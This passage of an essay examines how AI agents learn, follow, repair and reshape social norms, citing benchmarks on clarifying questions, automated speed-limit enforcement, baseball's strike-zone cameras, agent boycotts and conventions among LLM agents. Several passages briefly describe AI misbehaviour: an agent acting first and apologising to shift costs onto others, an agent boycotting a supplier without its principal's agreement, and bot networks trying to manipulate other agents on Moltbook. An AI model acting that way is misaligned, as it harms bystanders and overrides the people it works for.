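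When agents ask questions, they often ask about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different users, only 24% of 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and the rest were irrelevant. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in more than 5% of cases.

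Agents can also ask too late. When an agent is clearing a drive, by the halfway point it may already have deleted a folder it should have asked about. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 incomplete office tasks each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, and its first question came 43% of the way through the work on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

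Training may help agents judge when a question is worthwhile. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for teaching this, produced an agent that asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask about 84% of the time. But vague instructions are recognizably vague, whereas an instruction to clear old folders seems complete to anyone who doesn't know the norm. The Decoder reports that in actual use, Claude Code stops to ask during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether Claude asked about the right things.

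### What the norm is, whether it applies and whether to follow it

The single number p combines different kinds of uncertainty. For example, the agent may not know whether the design firm has any norm about other people's folders. To find out, it can watch what staff do, search old messages or ask almost any experienced colleague, and it can reuse the answer many times.

The agent may instead know the norm but not whether it applies to this folder, because the woman who made the folder left the firm in March. Watching how people treat ordinary folders won't help much with an unusual one. The agent should first look for facts, such as who took over her projects, and then ask that person about the folder. It should be cautious about applying the answer to other folders, because the next one may belong to someone who is only on leave.

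The agent would learn more by asking whether people mind others clearing their old folders, and whether it matters that the owner has left. If it asked only "May I clear this folder?", it could not tell from a plain no which of these two questions had been answered.

The agent may also be sure that a norm exists and applies, but doubt whether anyone should follow it. Suppose the staff always delete clients' complaints before the yearly audit and expect the agent to do so too. Deleting them breaks no norm among the staff, so p is close to zero and the calculation favors deletion. That result is wrong because it leaves out the harm to clients and auditors, who are not there to object. More observation would only make the agent surer that the norm exists, and asking another member of staff would probably do the same. The agent should keep the complaints and raise the matter with someone who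 has authority over the audit and nothing to gain from the deletion.

### Repairing a mistake

An agent that follows these calculations perfectly will still break norms. If it acts whenever p is 0.04, one in 25 of those actions will break a norm.

The agent first has to notice that it has made a mistake. Many people complain to someone else or not at all, so it should check later whether anyone has restored the folder or asked where it went. If it finds a problem halfway through a batch of 20 folders, it should stop before explaining itself. Li and colleagues found in NormGym that a rebuke alone doesn't ensure that an agent changes course.

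The agent should then apologise to the person it wronged, as well as tell its principal. A useful apology says what the agent did and what it will do about it. In Shasta County, a cattle owner who apologises for a stray cow also has to come and fetch it. An agent gives up nothing by apologising, so colleagues have good reason to judge it by what it does next.

Undoing the mistake quickly is usually right, but it can cause further damage. If the owner has already rebuilt the folder, restoring the old version could overwrite her new work, so the agent should ask her first.

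Finally, the agent needs to keep a dated note of what it did, who objected and why, and share it with any other agent working on the drive. The lesson it records can easily be too broad or too narrow. "Never touch the shared drive" would keep it from doing its work there, while "never clear this folder" would let it repeat the mistake with another folder. If the objection doesn't make the scope clear, the agent should ask about it when it apologises.

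An agent that repairs its violations well has less need to ask beforehand. If it catches four violations in five, and repair reduces the time lost to each of those from 40 minutes to 15, the average loss per violation falls to 20 minutes, and the agent can act without asking until p reaches 0.1 instead of 0.05. But an agent could exploit this by acting first and apologising every time, which saves its principal's time by wasting other people's.

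Before each action, the agent should also record how likely it thinks the action is to break a norm. If it gave 100 actions a 5% chance each and 20 of them drew justified complaints, its estimates were far too low. The true number of violations is probably higher, because some people will not have complained.

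## How AI agents could change the norms they join

The agent on the design firm's shared drive estimates a norm as if its own behaviour had no effect on it. That assumption is roughly true for one agent in a large office. But a norm depends on what members do, expect and punish. If agents do most of the filing, their habits become the local practice, and the violations they overlook affect what everyone else can do without being punished.

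### Cheaper claims between neighbours

Ellickson thought Shasta County's ranchers ignored trespass law partly because using it was more trouble than the lost grass was worth. An AI agent could find the statute, estimate the damage and draft a claim in minutes. If that trouble kept neighbours from using the law, agents would probably lead them to settle some disputes by their legal rights instead of local norms. This is an inference from Ellickson's explanation, not a prediction he made.

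A landowner gains from a claim if he expects to win more than the cost of claiming plus the value of the goodwill he loses. Suppose someone's cattle eat $300 worth of his hay and he has an 80% chance of winning, so the claim is worth $240 on average. If claiming costs $400 in time and fees, he should not claim against anyone. If an agent cuts that to $40, he should claim against a stranger, but against a neighbour only if the neighbour's goodwill is worth less than $200. The goodwill of someone who will help with water, fences and fires for decades is probably worth far more.

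The manufacturers Macaulay studied had lawyers but seldom used them against firms they hoped to keep dealing with, which supports this counter-argument. Making the law cheaper to use would therefore probably affect dealings between old neighbours least. The first new claims would come from people with little to lose locally, such as someone who has just bought a ranchette and expects to sell it in two years.

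But after one claim, other neighbours may become more careful about doing favours, as Bernstein feared grain merchants would. Each favour they withhold makes goodwill worth less and the next claim more attractive, so a few litigious newcomers could weaken a norm that most residents still liked.

Making legal action easier also helps both sides of a dispute. An agent could have drafted Ellis's countersuit as quickly as Heinz's claim. An agent that knew the local norms might also advise its principal to telephone the neighbour before suing.

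### Five hundred speeding tickets in an hour

The cost of enforcing the law can protect people in ways that no statute mentions. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) quotes the legal scholar Harry Surden's observation that society has often relied on the cost of collecting and analysing information to protect anonymity. The paper argues that legislators similarly wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would be expensive and therefore incomplete.

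Hartzog, Conti and two other academics had already tested what happens when a machine removes that cost. They asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point. The programmers had two weeks to work with a record of speeds from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a file of the speed limits along the route. The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law, and gave other programmers a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

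All the programs used the same hour-long drive. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, some issued no tickets and others issued one for every speed reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in that hour, on a route that had at most two police cars on any day and often had none.

Some of this variation came from the different instructions, but the programmers also had to settle questions that the law leaves open, including whether to tolerate slight speeding, as most police officers do, and whether a minute of continuous speeding was one offence or dozens. The car also went over the limit on hills when the driver had set the cruise control to exactly that speed. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed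 by their own programs, only one said yes, and she wanted a secret exemption.

Exact enforcement can make the average penalty for a violation much heavier without changing the law. Suppose the fine for speeding is $150 and police catch one violation in 300. The average penalty per violation is 50 cents. A system that catches every violation raises it to $150, and the legislature would have to cut the fine to 50 cents to restore the old average. If it leaves the fine alone, drivers will probably abandon the custom of going slightly over the limit, even though nobody decided that the custom was bad.

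An agent could have this effect at work without punishing anyone. If the care robot logs the exact time of every breakfast, the manager receives a list of violations that she could previously overlook. She then has to enforce the seven o'clock rule, change it or visibly ignore it.

Hartzog and colleagues propose that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human judgement or inefficiency in another. For example, if cameras detect violations, a person should review them before anyone gets a fine. Designers can also build some tolerance into the machine, like the grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds that red-light cameras often allow.

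The best case for exact enforcement is that human leniency is unequal. A police officer may let a neighbour off and fine a stranger, while a program treats both alike, and Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce this kind of bias. Where a rule is minor and everyone breaks it, a legislature could write the tolerance into the law so that everyone gets it. This would lose some flexibility, since an officer can also consider that a driver is rushing someone to hospital.

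The experiment is evidence that "enforce the speed limit" is an incomplete instruction, even with exact data. It doesn't show how drivers would respond, because it involved one car, mock tickets and students without legal training.

### Fitting the machine to the practice

Major League Baseball faced a similar choice and chose to change the machine. When a batter doesn't swing, an umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate. The rulebook defines the box, but umpires have never called it exactly as written. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) traces the league's seven years of experiments with cameras that track the ball and call pitches automatically.

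In 2019 the system enforced a three-dimensional strike zone, as the rulebook requires. Players found it uncomfortable, particularly for curveballs, which drop sharply as they cross the plate. A curveball that clips any part of the zone is officially a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball. The league asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes. It then replaced the three-dimensional zone with a flat one and eventually moved that to the middle of the plate, where fewer of these curveballs count as strikes.

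The league also considered how often to use the machine. In its 2024 survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred a challenge system, 38% wanted human umpires alone, and 8% wanted the machine to make every call. The league adopted challenges for the 2026 season. Umpires make the calls, and a team can appeal to the machine until it has lost two appeals in a game.

Wang and colleagues argue that a system like this is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of the written rule. If so, automation can preserve a local practice but also stop it from changing. Umpires could once shift the strike zone gradually through their calls, but now a team can appeal any call that departs from the programmed zone.

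The league tried several heights for the zone rather than simply copying the umpires, because it wanted more balls in play, which fans enjoy. The version it chose slightly reduced strikeouts in testing. This account of its reasons relies heavily on interviews with seven of its own executives. The league spent years consulting the people affected, and it had the authority to make the final decision. A care home that buys a robot has the same authority over its own rules, but it probably won't spend seven years testing them.

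### Agents that punish

Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors want agents to help enforce norms because, in the Hadfield-Weingast model, compliance depends on the expectation of punishment. If agents that choose only on price and quality replace human customers, sellers who break norms can expect less punishment.

Suppose a seller has 100 customers, would gain $10,000 by ignoring a court order, and would lose $200 for each customer who left in protest. If 60 would leave, he would lose $12,000, so he obeys. Now suppose AI agents that never leave take over the buying for 30 of the customers. If the remaining 70 are as willing to leave as before, only 42 go, and he loses $8,400, which is less than he gains by ignoring the order. Replacing 17 customers would be enough to make ignoring it profitable. Even fewer might be enough, because in the model people join a boycott only when they expect enough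 others to join.

This is a good argument that agents' indifference would have consequences, but it doesn't show that agents would punish well. One danger is that they would all make the same mistake. If each of 100 customers has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a seller broke a norm, and they judge independently, the seller loses about five of them. If one model judges for all 100, the seller has a 5% chance of losing everyone. The average loss is the same, but a seller can survive losing five customers and may not survive losing all 100.

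*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes "implicit social scoring" in social welfare among the patterns that interacting agents could produce. The scenario is hypothetical, but a shared mistake would be especially serious in welfare, because someone whom every agent treats as untrustworthy may have nowhere else to apply.

People may also deny that an agent has standing to punish them. The Turkana disapprove of members who punish irresponsibly, and a care home's staff would be unlikely to accept a rebuke from a robot in its first week. When an agent boycotts a supplier, its principal bears the cost and may not have agreed to the boycott. The principal may also profit if the agent uses a small violation as an excuse to escape a bad contract, and punishment that brings a profit can reduce cooperation.

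A cautious agent could meet some of these objections by leaving rebukes to people and limiting itself to choices its principal is entitled to make, such as where to buy. It should ask the principal before boycotting a supplier, and tell the supplier why so that the supplier can correct a mistake.

That would not settle who decides what deserves punishment. A developer whose model runs millions of agents could make a lawful business almost impossible to run by training them to avoid it. Hadfield and her co-authors propose Model Specification Institutions that would take that decision away from developers, which is the right kind of answer, but none has been set up yet. Developers have less reason to listen to the suppliers that their customers' agents avoid than baseball's league had to listen to players and umpires, because the league couldn't stage a game without them.

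### Conventions that models form among themselves

Agents may also bring new conventions with them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five turns, and the prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group.

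The groups nevertheless agreed on a single letter. Agreement took about 15 rounds with three of the four models tested, and longer with the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The letters should have been equally likely to win, but some won much more often than others, partly because some models preferred certain letters from the start. To look for other causes, Ashery and colleagues cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 initially chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third turn, they chose it 56.3% of the time.

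The bias came from how the agents responded to their history. After failing twice, first by playing Q against M and then M against Q, an agent chose M next 54.9% of the time. If agents had treated the two letters as interchangeable, an agent with the opposite history would have chosen Q 54.9% of the time. Instead, an agent with that history chose M 84.8% of the time. A developer that tested only an agent's first choice would have missed this bias.

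Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to test how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In the 2% case, one agent in a group of 48 was enough. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

These agreements are conventions rather than social norms in Bicchieri's sense, since nobody disapproved of an agent that chose the wrong letter. The agents remembered only five turns, which may have made them unusually easy to switch to a different convention. The models date from 2024 or earlier, every group consisted of copies of one model, and no people took part. The results show that safe, unbiased behaviour from one agent doesn't guarantee the same from a group, but given these limits, they don't show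 that a few agents could overturn a human norm.

### Complaints on a network of agents

A much larger group formed in January 2026 on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people can only watch. For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected a month of activity by 148,000 agents. They clustered similar posts within each of 189 communities and had a language model judge whether the most typical posts in each cluster followed a clear norm. The model found at least one cluster that did in 130 of the communities.

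A repeated pattern is weak evidence of a norm, because it may be only a habit. Feng and colleagues tested the language model on posts about a token-trading scheme, which contain a recognisable piece of code, and the model identified them almost perfectly. This shows only that the model can recognise near-identical posts, not that anyone expected other agents to write that way.

On 9 February, those posts made up 96% of everything on the network, and they spread into 47 of the 160 communities that had nothing to do with trading. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme in such communities, of which 305 were complaints. Some agents complained even though the scheme had never reached their own community. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) similarly found that potentially risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm.

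The agents probably picked up this behaviour from the years of human forum posts their models had learned from, in which people complain about spam and warn each other about scams. Ashery's experiment with letters is better evidence that models can form a convention of their own, because people have no custom of preferring M to Q.

It is also unclear whether the complaints changed anything. Nearly two thirds of posts on Moltbook received no comments, and only 0.5% of conversations included a reply to a reply. Some of the apparent agreement may not have been independent. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites an analysis by Riegler and Gautam that found coordinated bot networks and attempts to manipulate other agents.

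An agent joining a place where other agents already work should therefore give their behaviour less weight than people's. If ten delivery robots running on the same model all avoid the front lift, their behaviour is closer to one observation than to ten. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated learners converged on pointless norms when they could watch only each other, and a building full of robots could do the same. Residents might then start to expect each other to use the back lift, and the norm would become real. To find out where the norm came from, an operator would need a record of which lift people used before the robots arrived.
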